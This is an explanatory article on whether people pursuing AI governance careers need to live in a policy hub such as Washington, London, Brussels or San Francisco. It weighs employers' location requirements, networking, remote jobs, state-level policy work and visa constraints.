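# Whether AI governance careers require moving to a policy hub

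## What career guides say about where to live

AI governance is the laws, rules, standards and institutions that steer how people build and use artificial intelligence, and the work of shaping them. Much of that work happens in policy hubs, cities where many of the people who make or directly influence AI policy live and work. The main ones are Washington, London, Brussels and San Francisco. Newcomers often hear that they should move to one. This advice is common in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and who wrote many of the guides to the field. One member, who spent four years in London, writes in *Moving to a hub, getting older, and heading home* that a move to London, Oxford, the San Francisco Bay Area or Washington is "often recommended as an obvious step".

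Written career guides mostly do not require a move to a policy hub. *AI policy in the US government*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, tells people who want federal jobs to expect to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, but it sets no location requirement for policy research. Guides to EU careers stress contacts inside the EU institutions but do not tell readers to settle in Brussels before applying. None of these guides makes living in San Francisco a condition of a governance career.

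### Research, implementation and engagement

Miles Brundage's *FAQs and General Advice on AI Policy Careers*, published in April 2024 while he was working at OpenAI, divides the field into policy research, policy implementation and policy engagement.

Policy research means studying AI policy questions and writing up the results. One policy research job is Research Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists the job's location as London or Washington.

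Policy implementation means drafting, administering or enforcing rules from inside a government or a company. In September 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had a vacancy of this kind in the safety unit of its AI Office in Brussels. According to the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board*, the hire would help enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

Policy engagement means meeting, briefing and persuading decision-makers. Brundage gives the example of someone who leads a company's relations with a particular outside group. In Brussels, such people often work in a firm's government affairs department, which lobbies officials. Entry-level jobs in these departments typically require one or two years' experience of EU affairs, according to *AI policy careers in the EU*, a 2019 guide based on interviews with people in and around the EU institutions.

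Many jobs mix the three. Brundage says a "trust and safety" team at an AI company does a lot of implementation, with some research and engagement on the side. He gives no advice about where to live. He writes that research not tied to a particular model or bill "can in theory happen anywhere", but he is comparing companies and governments with universities and nonprofits, rather than comparing locations. He adds that people inside companies tend to notice some questions first because they have information that outsiders lack.

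Employers sometimes set different location requirements for policy and research work. Pour Demain, a non-governmental organisation that was hiring in August 2026, based its policy track in Brussels but gave those on its research track some freedom to combine time in Brussels with remote work.

### What each hub contains

Washington has Congress, the White House and the headquarters of the federal departments. The Commerce Department includes the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the bureau that controls exports of advanced chips. Think tanks such as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are close by and supply officials with analysis.

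London is home to the British government, including its AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. In a 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, the institute promises "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in the city, and GovAI opened a new office there in 2025.

In Brussels, the European Commission drafts EU law, and the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, negotiate over it. The Commission's AI Office enforces the AI Act's rules for companies that offer the most advanced models. Think tanks and company lobbyists work near these institutions.

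San Francisco is a different sort of hub because its importance comes from companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters there, and both employ people to write policy and deal with governments. But a policy design job at Anthropic, listed on the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board*, was open to people in San Francisco, New York or Washington. California's legislature meets about 90 miles away, in Sacramento. In 2025 it passed SB 53, which makes large AI developers publish their plans for reducing catastrophic risks.

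### The advice on Washington

The clearest location requirement is for US federal jobs. In its review, 80,000 Hours writes that most of these jobs require US citizenship and a "willingness to live in or regularly travel to DC". It later puts this slightly more strongly, writing that applicants must be "willing to live in DC or spend a lot of time there". Both phrases allow for someone who lives elsewhere and travels. But 80,000 Hours also writes that "Government policy roles are typically in-person office jobs", which leaves much less room for living elsewhere, although "most" and "typically" allow for exceptions.

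80,000 Hours also writes in the review that "the government runs on networks" and that a person trying to break into a new corner of Washington may well need 20 to 30 informal conversations over coffee. It does not specify whether those conversations must be in person.

80,000 Hours' broader guide, *The US AI policy landscape* (November 2025), covers the White House, federal agencies, Congress, state governments and think tanks. It states that "Policy is highly network-driven", so newcomers comparing jobs should ask whom each one would bring them into contact with and how much it would teach them about the way people in Washington talk and think. The guide also recommends state government jobs, including to readers who are "just not looking to move to DC", although 80,000 Hours thinks federal work usually offers more scope for impact. Its general advice on US policy careers therefore favors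 Washington, with state government as an alternative for people who do not want to move there.

Career guides give students firmer advice. 80,000 Hours' *US policy master's degrees* recommends a university in Washington because students can work or intern in policy while they study and because most federal policy jobs are in the city. Most federal employees overall work elsewhere. 80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) put the number in Washington at about 370,000 out of 2.3 million, or roughly one in six, excluding the postal service.

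*Advice for undergraduates interested in US policy* makes the most explicit argument that location matters. Its writers had worked in Washington for several years and collected tips from about 20 other policy professionals. They argue that because "networking benefits are significantly tied to a geographic location", a student aiming at federal policy should spend at least one summer or semester interning in Washington. They add that even weekend trips can be valuable if the student arranges several meetings in advance. For students who cannot go, they suggest internships in state capitals or the Virtual Student Federal Service, a fully remote federal programme that takes seven to ten hours a week for nine months.

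80,000 Hours refers readers to Emerging Tech Policy Careers for more detail on networking, state-level careers and options for foreigners. The Horizon Institute for Public Service runs the website, which is free.

### The advice on research

80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* sets no requirement about where to live and describes most research as fairly independent work. It names prior research experience as the most important qualification and suggests that beginners publish analyses on a blog and ask people they respect for comments. It also encourages readers to approach researchers directly, since the field is small and a conversation can lead to a job.

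Research jobs can still be tied to a place, even where the guide does not mention one. Several employers on 80,000 Hours' list, including CSET and GovAI, have their offices in hubs. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes three-month fellowships for 74 people, with groups in London and Washington, and plans for a larger presence in Washington. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, advertised on the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board* for a governance researcher in San Francisco or London. A reader could follow the guide from a small town and then find that the job is in a capital. There are exceptions, such as The Future Society, a policy nonprofit that listed governance roles on its European team as remote, with Brussels "preferred".

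### The advice on Brussels, London and San Francisco

In early 2026, several current and former European Commission staff argued for EU careers in *More EAs should consider working for the EU* ("EAs" are effective altruists). They do not tell readers to move to Brussels first, but they warn that the Commission often fills temporary posts, about a third of its staff, without advertising them publicly, so candidates need some contacts inside the EU institutions to hear of them. Most young people therefore start with a traineeship of about five months. Contacts matter less for the other main route, a competitive exam for permanent civil service posts. Most Commission staff entered this way, and the general entry-level exam is open to any EU citizen with a bachelor's degree.

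The older *AI policy careers in the EU* is similar in this respect. It recommends traineeships at the Commission or the Parliament as a way to gain experience and build a network in Brussels. Trainees would live there for the traineeship, but the guide does not advise moving there in the hope of finding one. In *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb '24)* (2024), a writer who had advised dozens of people complained that many of them did not know how Brussels works or what was "the talk of the town". To remedy this, the writer offered a set of resources to study.

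British career advice is less detailed. 80,000 Hours' *UK Government*, a short profile on its job board, contains nothing about having to live in London. Employers are more specific. In *Strategy Lead*, an advertisement for a post at the AI Security Institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects staff to spend 40 to 60 per cent of their time in the office, measured over a month, which is two or three days a week for a full-time employee. Someone could commute a long way on that schedule, but could hardly live in another country.

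San Francisco appears in this literature mainly as a place where effective altruists live. Brobin (2025), in *Are there any EA hubs that are both warm and sunny?*, reproduces a list of effective altruism hubs that he attributes to 80,000 Hours. The list includes the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Oxford, Cambridge, and Washington, which is marked "especially for US policy". The Bay Area has no such note. Advice to live in the Bay Area for an AI governance career may therefore have started as advice about the effective altruism community.

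### Three claims in one piece of advice

"You need to be in Washington" can mean that the job requires working on site, that people make useful contacts face to face, or that influence depends on being near decision-makers. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a job when the others are false.

Employers decide whether a job requires working on site, and candidates can usually find out from the advertisement. The requirement applies only to people who have the job, so it is a reason to move only after an offer.

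The claim about contacts concerns how people get hired, and it rests on the idea of career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that make later jobs easier to get. 80,000 Hours describes it as the "knowledge, context, networks, and credibility that let you navigate the policy world", and advises people early in their careers to prioritize building it over working on AI immediately. For that reason, even an internship spent largely answering phones in Congress may be worth taking. Location matters more for some parts of career capital than others, since getting to know a committee's staff is harder from a distance but a published paper counts just as much wherever its author wrote it. The guides give good reason to think that contacts matter but much less evidence that a person must live in a city to make them, and the advice to undergraduates about weekend trips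 suggests that some contacts need only a visit.

Influence is the hardest of the three to assess. The argument for being close to decision-makers relies on policy windows, short periods in which a policy change becomes politically possible. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and which widened the US government's surveillance powers. Because six weeks is too short to build a reputation, *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, an 80,000 Hours post from February 2026, advises acquiring expertise and connections beforehand, so as to be the person officials consult when a window opens.

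Closeness in this sense may depend more on a person's position than on their address. *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by Commission staff, reports that an official's power over decisions depends less on seniority than on working in exactly the right unit, and that most Commission jobs have fairly little impact. Someone can therefore live in Brussels and work for the Commission but have little influence over decisions about AI.

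## The case for moving to a policy hub

The case for moving begins with officials' limited time. A member of Congress votes on farm subsidies, hospital funding and export controls as well as AI, and cannot become an expert in all of them. 80,000 Hours writes that politicians therefore "rely heavily on people they trust" to help them form views. Trust usually takes repeated meetings to build, and officials settle many questions in informal conversation. When a crisis makes new rules possible, they call people they already know. On this argument, someone who lives far away might never be consulted, even if they have the best proposal.

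### How officials come to trust people

Lawmakers have small staffs and many demands on their time. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that British parliamentarians often have teams of two to five people, who have little time to look for technical papers. García Martínez has held more than 150 meetings with parliamentarians and their teams on behalf of ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

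A college student who has talked to congressional staff describes something similar in *Good ideas aren't enough in AI policy*. Constituents contact lawmakers about everything from unpaid rent to potholes, and some callers are only trying to embarrass them. Lawmakers therefore usually leave a new issue alone until people and institutions they trust vouch for it, and then they check with their backers and interest groups. The student admits to not being an expert, but the account fits what 80,000 Hours writes, and it would explain why a well-argued paper from a stranger so often has no effect.

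Trust also depends on small courtesies. García Martínez recalls arriving with a colleague for a short meeting at Portcullis House, where MPs have offices. The meeting was already running late when the MP offered to fetch them coffee. García Martínez saw the queue and declined, but the colleague accepted. The colleague later explained that visitors who only have time for their talking points look as if they want to sell something and leave. García Martínez now accepts the coffee. This is only one story, but video calls offer few chances for this kind of courtesy.

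Building a network takes many such meetings. Someone living in Washington who had two or three a week around a job would finish 80,000 Hours' 20 to 30 informal chats in two or three months. A visitor could fit the same number into a couple of busy trips, but would have to travel again to see anyone a second time.

People who live in a policy hub also meet others without arranging to. Emmy Ly, a former security engineer, interned in late 2025 at TechCongress, which recruits technologists to work in Congress. In TechCongress' *How Can Engineers Break Into Tech Policy*, Ly describes going to a panel on Capitol Hill, a book launch in a bar and a party at a mini-golf venue, and concludes that "Policy careers are built on relationships." Almost everyone Ly approached was happy to talk. Ly also found newsletters, podcasts and social media useful for following the debates, and those are available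 anywhere.

Informal decisions are harder to follow from a distance. 80,000 Hours writes that government decisions "often get made through informal conversations rather than formal processes". Anyone can comment on a public consultation before its published deadline, but an outsider may not learn that an informal conversation took place. Insiders get asked to comment on drafts and invited to meetings with more powerful people, which makes them better known and leads to more invitations.

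### Policy windows

Being known matters most during a policy window. In a 2023 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the journalist Ezra Klein predicted that the United States would regulate AI after something went wrong, such as a death, a failure of critical infrastructure or an enormous scam. Congress would then choose from ideas that were already available, he said, and that came from sources lawmakers trusted and had some relationship with. Building a reputation and relationships takes longer than the few weeks a good team needs to write a proposal.

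According to 80,000 Hours, people who had worked on biosecurity for years became trusted advisers on major decisions almost immediately during the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas someone who switches to an issue after a window for policy change opens may be too late to have much effect.

*Good ideas aren't enough in AI policy* gives a more detailed example from the 2025 fight in Congress over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. In the last 72 hours before the Senate vote, the outcome depended on Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who had campaigned on protecting children online. Ted Cruz, who was behind the ban, offered her a compromise that would shorten it to five years and make some allowance for child safety. Opponents collected more than a hundred signatures from children's safety groups. LawAI, a group of legal experts, quickly analysed the compromise and found that it would not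 protect children as Blackburn had believed. She turned against it, and the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Nobody had time to introduce themselves in those three days. The analysis mattered because it was quick and because Blackburn's office took it seriously. But people can send a legal memo to a senator's office from any city, so the episode is better evidence for the value of being trusted than for the value of living in Washington.

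Opportunities for AI policy may now be arising more often. In *The current bottleneck is political will*, the head of a think tank argues that the release of the AI model Fable 5 in 2026 "cracked open a brief window of attention" among policymakers, most of whom were still worrying about the wrong risks. The writer tells readers to discount this argument because the think tank does outreach to policymakers.

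Klein thought that even a small community of AI governance experts could have a large influence on the US government, but that they would have to move to Washington and spend years getting to know people there, rather than clustering in universities and AI companies.

### What employers require

Employers hiring people to deal with officials mostly agree with Klein. OpenAI's *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs* manages the company's relationships with senators, representatives and their staff. The job is in Washington rather than at the San Francisco headquarters, and the company offers relocation help.

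ControlAI's *Policy Advisor* also works on site in Washington. On a typical day, the advisor might email dozens of congressional staff in the morning, help with a briefing over lunch and visit congressional offices in the afternoon. ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 300 of these offices in just over a year. Its *(UK) Policy Advisor* works on site in London and briefs parliamentarians in Westminster. Nobody could keep up either schedule by commuting from another region.

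GovAI mainly does research and has remote staff in several places, including San Francisco. But in summer 2026 it advertised for a *DC Chief of Staff* to run its operation in Washington, which it called the place "where AI policy is being decided". The person hired will live there and build the "relationships, and physical presence" that GovAI thinks it needs. At the time, GovAI had six researchers on its US policy team and hoped eventually to have dozens.

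Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, made a similar choice. Its headquarters are in San Francisco, but its staff who focus on the US government work in the Washington area. In October 2025 it was recruiting a *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, and it offered to pay for a workspace outside the home if the adviser lived near Washington. By summer 2026 its rules were stricter. For *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, it wanted people to work full-time in its Washington office, and applicants from elsewhere would have to relocate, with some help towards the cost. Most of these jobs involve choosing which organisations to fund, and Coefficient Giving evidently thinks its grantmakers need to know the people involved, even though they could in principle read grant proposals anywhere. It was more flexible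 about communications, and a job board listed its *Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Strategic Communications* role as remote in January 2026.

Jobs implementing policy are usually located where the implementing institution is. According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the Commission expects to hire about 40 contract agents during 2027 to help enforce the AI Act, if the budget allows. The jobs are in Brussels and open only to EU citizens. The Commission wants technologists, lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, whose tasks will include testing AI models and investigating possible infringements. The first contract lasts a year, and extensions can bring the total to six years. The new hires would enlarge the office by roughly a quarter, since Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* puts its current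 staff at just over 140.

The British government is a little more flexible. The AI Security Institute's strategy lead advises ministers on AI security and prepares them for questions in Parliament. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which employs the strategy lead, does not normally allow fully remote work, but staff may be able to spend their office days outside London. In another advertisement, the institute says some staff can work from government offices in Birmingham, Cardiff, Darlington, Edinburgh, Salford or Bristol.

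These jobs are not a representative sample, and most of them involve engagement or implementation, but they show that some employers will pay to have such staff close to officials. Several of these employers also want experience that is difficult to get from a distance, so someone who waits for an offer before moving may never qualify for one. OpenAI asks for at least eight years of working with Republicans in the federal government. GovAI wants a record of operating effectively in Washington, and Coefficient Giving is looking for people who have spent time in the city's technology policy scene.

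ControlAI is an exception because it considers people early in their careers and does not require a background in AI safety. Its London job does not require knowledge of Parliament either, since ControlAI expects new staff to learn quickly. A beginner could apply for either the London or the Washington job from elsewhere and move after being hired, although the Washington job is open only to people who can already work legally in the United States.

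### The argument for San Francisco

San Francisco is not a seat of national government, so the argument about trusted advisers hardly applies there. The case for moving there is access to inside information. Brundage writes that even where research could in theory happen anywhere, "empirically it won't be done outside certain labs". People at AI companies work with new models and hear about results that the companies keep private, while outsiders may not know there is anything to study.

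Noticing a problem early matters because policy research goes out of date. Brundage thinks many AI policy papers come too early, when they are too abstract to inform a decision, or too late, after the decision has been made. Even a month's delay may make a paper less useful. A researcher with inside access has a better chance of seeing a policy window coming and finishing in time.

Lawmakers also want to hear from the companies. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic met with a House committee to discuss AI models with advanced hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Representative Andy Ogles said that "Congress is light years behind" after an earlier briefing on the dangers of AI tools.

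All this is a better argument for working at an AI company than for living in San Francisco. Brundage says he spent part of his day at OpenAI reading Slack messages about other teams' work. An employee in the Washington office could do the same. A person who moves to San Francisco without a job at one of the companies doesn't get this access and can at best hear things from friends who work there.

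Brundage warns that company employees have inside information but find it harder to publish their own views, and that other people rarely see them as neutral. He adds that governments also have an information advantage, because officials know more about which policies are feasible. That advantage is a reason to take a government job in Washington, London or Brussels.

### Living in a hub without access

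One objection is that a person can live in Washington for years without meeting anyone who makes decisions about AI. Even think tanks have this problem, and 80,000 Hours calls "distance from actual decision makers" the biggest drawback of working for one. It describes their influence as "lumpy", meaning occasionally very large but hard to predict. Its guide quotes Andrew Selee, a former executive at the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, who thought most think tanks would fail most of the time if judged by whether governments carried out their proposals. A newcomer who arrives without a job is likely to find it even harder to reach decision makers.

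Defenders reply that think tanks gain influence largely through contacts. The most effective ones know congressional staff and officials well enough to send the right person the right research when they need it. Klein likewise says that a report nobody seems to read might have only seven readers, but five of them could be the congressional staff who handle the issue.

Think tanks also supply government with staff. New administrations recruit from think tanks that share their politics, and many junior congressional staff started at one. A junior researcher sometimes gets a first government job because a senior colleague has just received an appointment. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours thinks the main benefit for a beginner is usually career capital rather than immediate influence. This argument is good for someone who has a think tank job, but much weaker for someone who has moved to Washington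 and is still looking for one.

ControlAI's campaign in London shows that access can come slowly even to an organisation based in a hub. It began in autumn 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and asked parliamentarians to sign a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. García Martínez writes that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. Support then grew steadily with each round of briefings. Once there were 40 or 50 supporters, they began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to get.

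By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed the statement, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an analysis based on ControlAI's own figures. This is a striking result for a small organisation that relied almost entirely on approaching strangers, though signing a statement is much easier than changing a law. Some of the meetings took place online, so it is hard to know how much being in London helped.

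## The case for working remotely or from another region

Policy research is largely reading, writing and discussing drafts, and people can do most of that anywhere with an internet connection. Some employers hire researchers who never live in a hub. Engagement and implementation are harder from a distance, but officials also make AI policy outside Washington, London and Brussels. US state legislatures and the governments of other countries need staff and advisers too. Many foreigners cannot legally take most policy jobs in Washington, even if they are willing to move.

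### Remote jobs and their conditions

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that advises Congress and federal officials, offers unusually flexible terms. In June 2026 it was hiring a researcher to study how AI might concentrate power in very few hands. According to the job listing, *Institutional Resilience Researcher*, the role is fully remote, travel is optional, and IAPS can employ people in most countries. Staff may have to join meetings during working hours in time zones from California to East Africa, so a researcher in Australia could have some very early or late calls.

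IAPS prefers, but does not require, candidates to live in Washington or be willing to move there. It pays staff in Washington or San Francisco 10 per cent more and those in London 5 per cent more, and says this is because of the value of meeting people there in person. For a researcher on $100,000, the Washington bonus would be about $10,000 a year.

The same think tank, IAPS, is stricter about location for other jobs. It wants its *Policy Director* to be in Washington, even though the director will mostly work remotely. It wants its *Special Projects Manager/(Senior) Associate*, who will join the team that runs its programmes, to be in Washington or the San Francisco Bay Area, with rare exceptions for London.

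GovAI makes a similar distinction within research. Its Research Scholar role lasts one year, and GovAI was preparing to take applications for it in July 2026. GovAI usually prefers scholars to live in London or Washington but considers people elsewhere, and it gives remote staff about $500 a month for a coworking space. The preference is stronger for people who plan to focus on one government's policies, who should ideally live in or near that government's capital. Someone studying the economics of AI would therefore have more freedom over where to live than someone studying federal AI bills.

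The Future Society offers remote jobs, but candidates should live in Europe, and it will consider other places only in exceptional circumstances (*AI Governance Roles, European Team (Analyst / Associate / Senior Associate)*, 2026). Analysts, who typically have no more than two years' experience, support research and outreach. Associates build relationships with policymakers and represent the organisation at international meetings, which almost certainly requires travel.

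In May 2026, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in the United States, was hiring a researcher on cybersecurity and AI. The fellow can work mostly in the Washington office or entirely remotely, with occasional travel to events and conferences (*Fellow, Technology and Innovation*, 2026). Think tank experience is helpful but not essential, so this is one of the few remote posts a newcomer could get.

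Remote engagement jobs exist as well, but they seem to go to people who already have contacts. The nonprofit Protect Democracy is seeking a *Tech Policy Strategist (AI for Democracy Action Lab)* to lead its AI team's dealings with federal and state officials. The job is remote within the United States, apart from two staff retreats a year and periodic trips, but applicants need at least 12 years' relevant experience, or ten and an advanced degree. Someone with that record has had time to get to know officials in person, so the posting is poor evidence that a beginner could do the same job from home.

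Remote researchers may also have to travel a good deal. The research track of Pour Demain Europe's *(Senior) Advisor, AI Safety* role involves regular trips to Brussels to work with the policy team and meet officials. In the application form, the organisation describes a Brussels base as the "ideal setup" and offers remote arrangements to exceptional candidates.

Remote jobs are a small part of the market. Of nine policy jobs on one page of the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board* in September 2026, only The Future Society's was remote. Newcomers can still try the work without moving. In summer 2026, IAPS ran a three-month fellowship, either remote or in Washington, meant for professionals switching to AI policy. It paid $15,000, or $22,000 for senior fellows.

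### The argument against expensive cities

In July 2026, an effective altruist in Sheffield, England, whom several people had urged to move to the Bay Area, argued on the movement's online forum that most of its members should live somewhere cheaper. The post, *most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* (matthes, 2026), addresses people who can mostly do their jobs from anywhere. Spare money is useful for a career as well as for donations, since someone with savings can start an organisation that may fail, study for longer or wait for a better job.

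matthes also doubts that people in hubs get much out of living there. Many of the author's friends in such cities work from home most days and go to no more than two effective altruism events a month. When they use a shared office, they often barely talk to anyone. The post allows for exceptions, including people whose team already works in one place and people early in their careers, who gain most from meeting others.

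Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that people can save at most what they currently spend, whereas a better job might multiply their earnings or influence many times over. This reader advised people to move to the centre of their own field, which for governance meant Washington. Another thought that two events a month add up to a lot of contact over a year. A third objected that few people have a job they can do from anywhere, and matthes admitted to being unsure how many do.

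The most important reply for AI governance was that people who work on policy have to be in capital cities. matthes agreed, calling them a great example of a group that cannot do its job from anywhere. With that concession, the argument no longer covers most engagement and implementation jobs, but it still applies to researchers whose employers do not mind where they live.

Some researchers may still lose out by leaving a hub. One commenter who moved home to Melbourne after six months in Oxford and four years in London suspected the move had caused "a large drop in impact". Going to conferences once or twice a year had not replaced the deeper relationships and chance conversations of London. Melbourne is an extreme case because of the time difference. According to a comment in the same discussion, living outside a hub may do less damage if a person stays in the same country and time zone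 as the main employers. Sheffield, for example, is about two hours from London by train.

Another commenter moved to Paraguay, saved most of their income and used consulting profits to start Sentinel, a forecasting group. That is the kind of risk matthes hopes cheap living will allow. But Sentinel's founder thought they might have achieved more in the United States if living there had helped them raise money. Neither commenter can know how the other choice would have turned out, and neither story is specifically about policy.

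### More hubs instead of more moves

Another answer is to bring the benefits of a hub to more cities. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* makes this case for AI safety, a related field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm. It proposes shared offices that would house new organisations, independent researchers and remote workers, and host local events.

The main argument is that requiring people to move costs the field experienced people in mid-career. A recent graduate can move to San Francisco fairly easily, but someone with an established life in Seattle often cannot, however strongly they believe in the work. The field may also lose potential founders, who might start something at home if they had colleagues nearby.

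Concentrating people in a few hubs may also make their ideas worse. People who work and socialise together can fall into groupthink and neglect unusual approaches. The article observes that the British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities, and argues that debate between them has improved the work of both. matthes also suspects that groupthink is more common in the biggest hubs. Both rely only on personal observation, but the worry is reasonable in policy, where a proposal has to persuade people far outside one social circle.

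*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* also sets out the objections. Running a good shared office takes money and the time of capable people who could be doing other work. A city may need a hub before its community can grow, but few people will fund a hub where there is no community. And having people concentrated in London, Washington or the Bay Area may be so useful that drawing some of them away would do harm overall, even if it helped those who cannot move.

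A shared office in Los Angeles would give a governance researcher colleagues but no officials to talk to. Austin, Denver and Atlanta, also candidates in the article, are state capitals, so people who worked there could get to know legislators as well as each other.

### State government

California, New York and Illinois all passed laws on the most advanced AI models while Congress was still debating its own. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers at AI companies. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois went further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of these companies, starting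 in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

*Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025) described US states as "regulators of first resort" on technologies where Congress had been slow to act. At least 19 states had adopted broad consumer privacy laws since 2018, and most of those laws also regulated automated decisions or profiling. In 2024 Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to work on proposals with companies and civil society. Such laws and offices create jobs in policy implementation.

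80,000 Hours considers state policy work less competitive than federal work and the field less crowded. The best-known programmes in the hubs are much harder to enter. According to GovAI's *Head of US Policy*, the organisation's fellowship attracts nearly 20,000 applications a year for just over 100 places. 80,000 Hours also says that new state staff often get more responsibility sooner. State governments have fewer employees and less technical expertise, so one capable person can make more difference. In many states a single party also controls the legislature, which makes it easier to pass laws.

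80,000 Hours thinks the five states that matter most are California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington. Illinois is not among them, which suggests it is hard to predict where the next important law will come from. For someone who already knows people in another state's legislature, that state may still be worth considering.

80,000 Hours thinks the skills gained in state government transfer well to federal work in Washington, since state staff see how federal programmes work in practice, but contacts and local knowledge may be of little use outside the state.

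A state job can also require a move, because the office is often in the state capital rather than the largest city. Springfield, the Illinois capital, is about 200 miles from Chicago, and Albany is about 150 miles from New York City. Many legislatures meet for only a few months, and the Texas legislature normally meets for about five months every two years. Some staff jobs last only as long as the session, so a person might rent a room for those months instead of moving, but would then need other work for the rest of the year.

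A state policy job can still be based in Washington. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for safeguards on AI, advertised a Washington job that involves following AI bills in all 50 states, giving evidence to legislators and building coalitions (*State Policy Lead*, 2026). The adviser would have to travel to state capitals wherever they lived, and would also make the case for state authority to the federal government.

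### The risk of federal preemption

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, could undo some of this work. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes the Trump administration's attempts to achieve this without a new statute. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws.

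Work on state AI policy can also be reversed without preemption. In May 2026, Colorado's legislature replaced the state's AI Act with a law that dropped many of the original safety and testing requirements. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the old law, but no court had ruled.

Congress can override state laws, and it has moved towards a narrower version of preemption. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, presented a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Their FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists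 SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of laws this clause targets.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption", an approach more favourable to the states. Broadband Breakfast explains that state laws that protect people more than the federal one would remain in force, while weaker laws would be overridden. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election, but think a federal standard could follow.

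The danger varies by state job. A legislative aide who specialises in safety rules for the largest developers would lose the most under the FRONTIER Act as it stood in July. An aide working on children's safety, the state's own use of AI or the companies that deploy it could continue that work, because the bill leaves those subjects to the states. Lawyers in a state attorney general's office might gain work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and enforce penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

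### Governments outside the hubs

People outside the United States can often work on policy in their own country. Pour Demain, which has staff in Switzerland and Brussels, deals directly with the Swiss parliament and federal administration. Pour Demain Europe says it has helped set the agenda for the AI summit that Switzerland will host in 2027. It also claims some credit for parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models and for the Commission's decision to recruit more staff for the AI Office. These claims come from its own recruitment advertisement, and many other groups pressed for the same things. But a small organisation probably has fewer competitors for officials' attention in Bern than in Washington.

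Former fellows of Talos Network, which trains people for AI governance careers in Europe, helped found the KIRA Center in Berlin and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. The Paris centre co-organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal in September 2025 for an international agreement on uses and behaviours of AI that no country should allow. Work in Berlin or Paris can also affect EU law through the Council of the EU.

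Such work still favours people who live near the government concerned. Someone from Zurich who wants to influence Swiss policy will have to spend time in Bern, but they probably speak the language, don't need a visa and can commute.

### Citizenship and visas

Many foreigners cannot choose to move to Washington for policy work. According to 80,000 Hours, non-citizens cannot hold most federal jobs or get the security clearance required for most White House jobs and many in defence, intelligence and foreign policy. Green card holders (permanent residents) can take some jobs in Congress, but 80,000 Hours warns that their status makes these even harder to get. Many think tanks accept non-citizens who have permission to work in the United States.

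Employers are more willing to sponsor visas for senior staff. GovAI can sponsor a US visa for its head of US policy, who will run its research in Washington. It can sponsor its one-year research scholars for British visas, but for US visas only in exceptional cases. A young researcher from India might therefore get a post in London with an organisation that could not bring them to Washington.

Working in Brussels is difficult for people without the right to work in the EU. The AI Office's new contract jobs are for EU citizens, and neither Pour Demain Europe nor The Future Society sponsors visas. The Future Society's staff must already have the right to live and work in the country where they are based, so even a remote job can depend on immigration law. Protect Democracy's staff all work inside the United States, so it is not an option for someone abroad.

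A job like the one at IAPS avoids most of these barriers. A researcher in Nairobi could study American AI policy for an American audience under a local contract, and they could take the job without first getting a US visa because the travel is optional.

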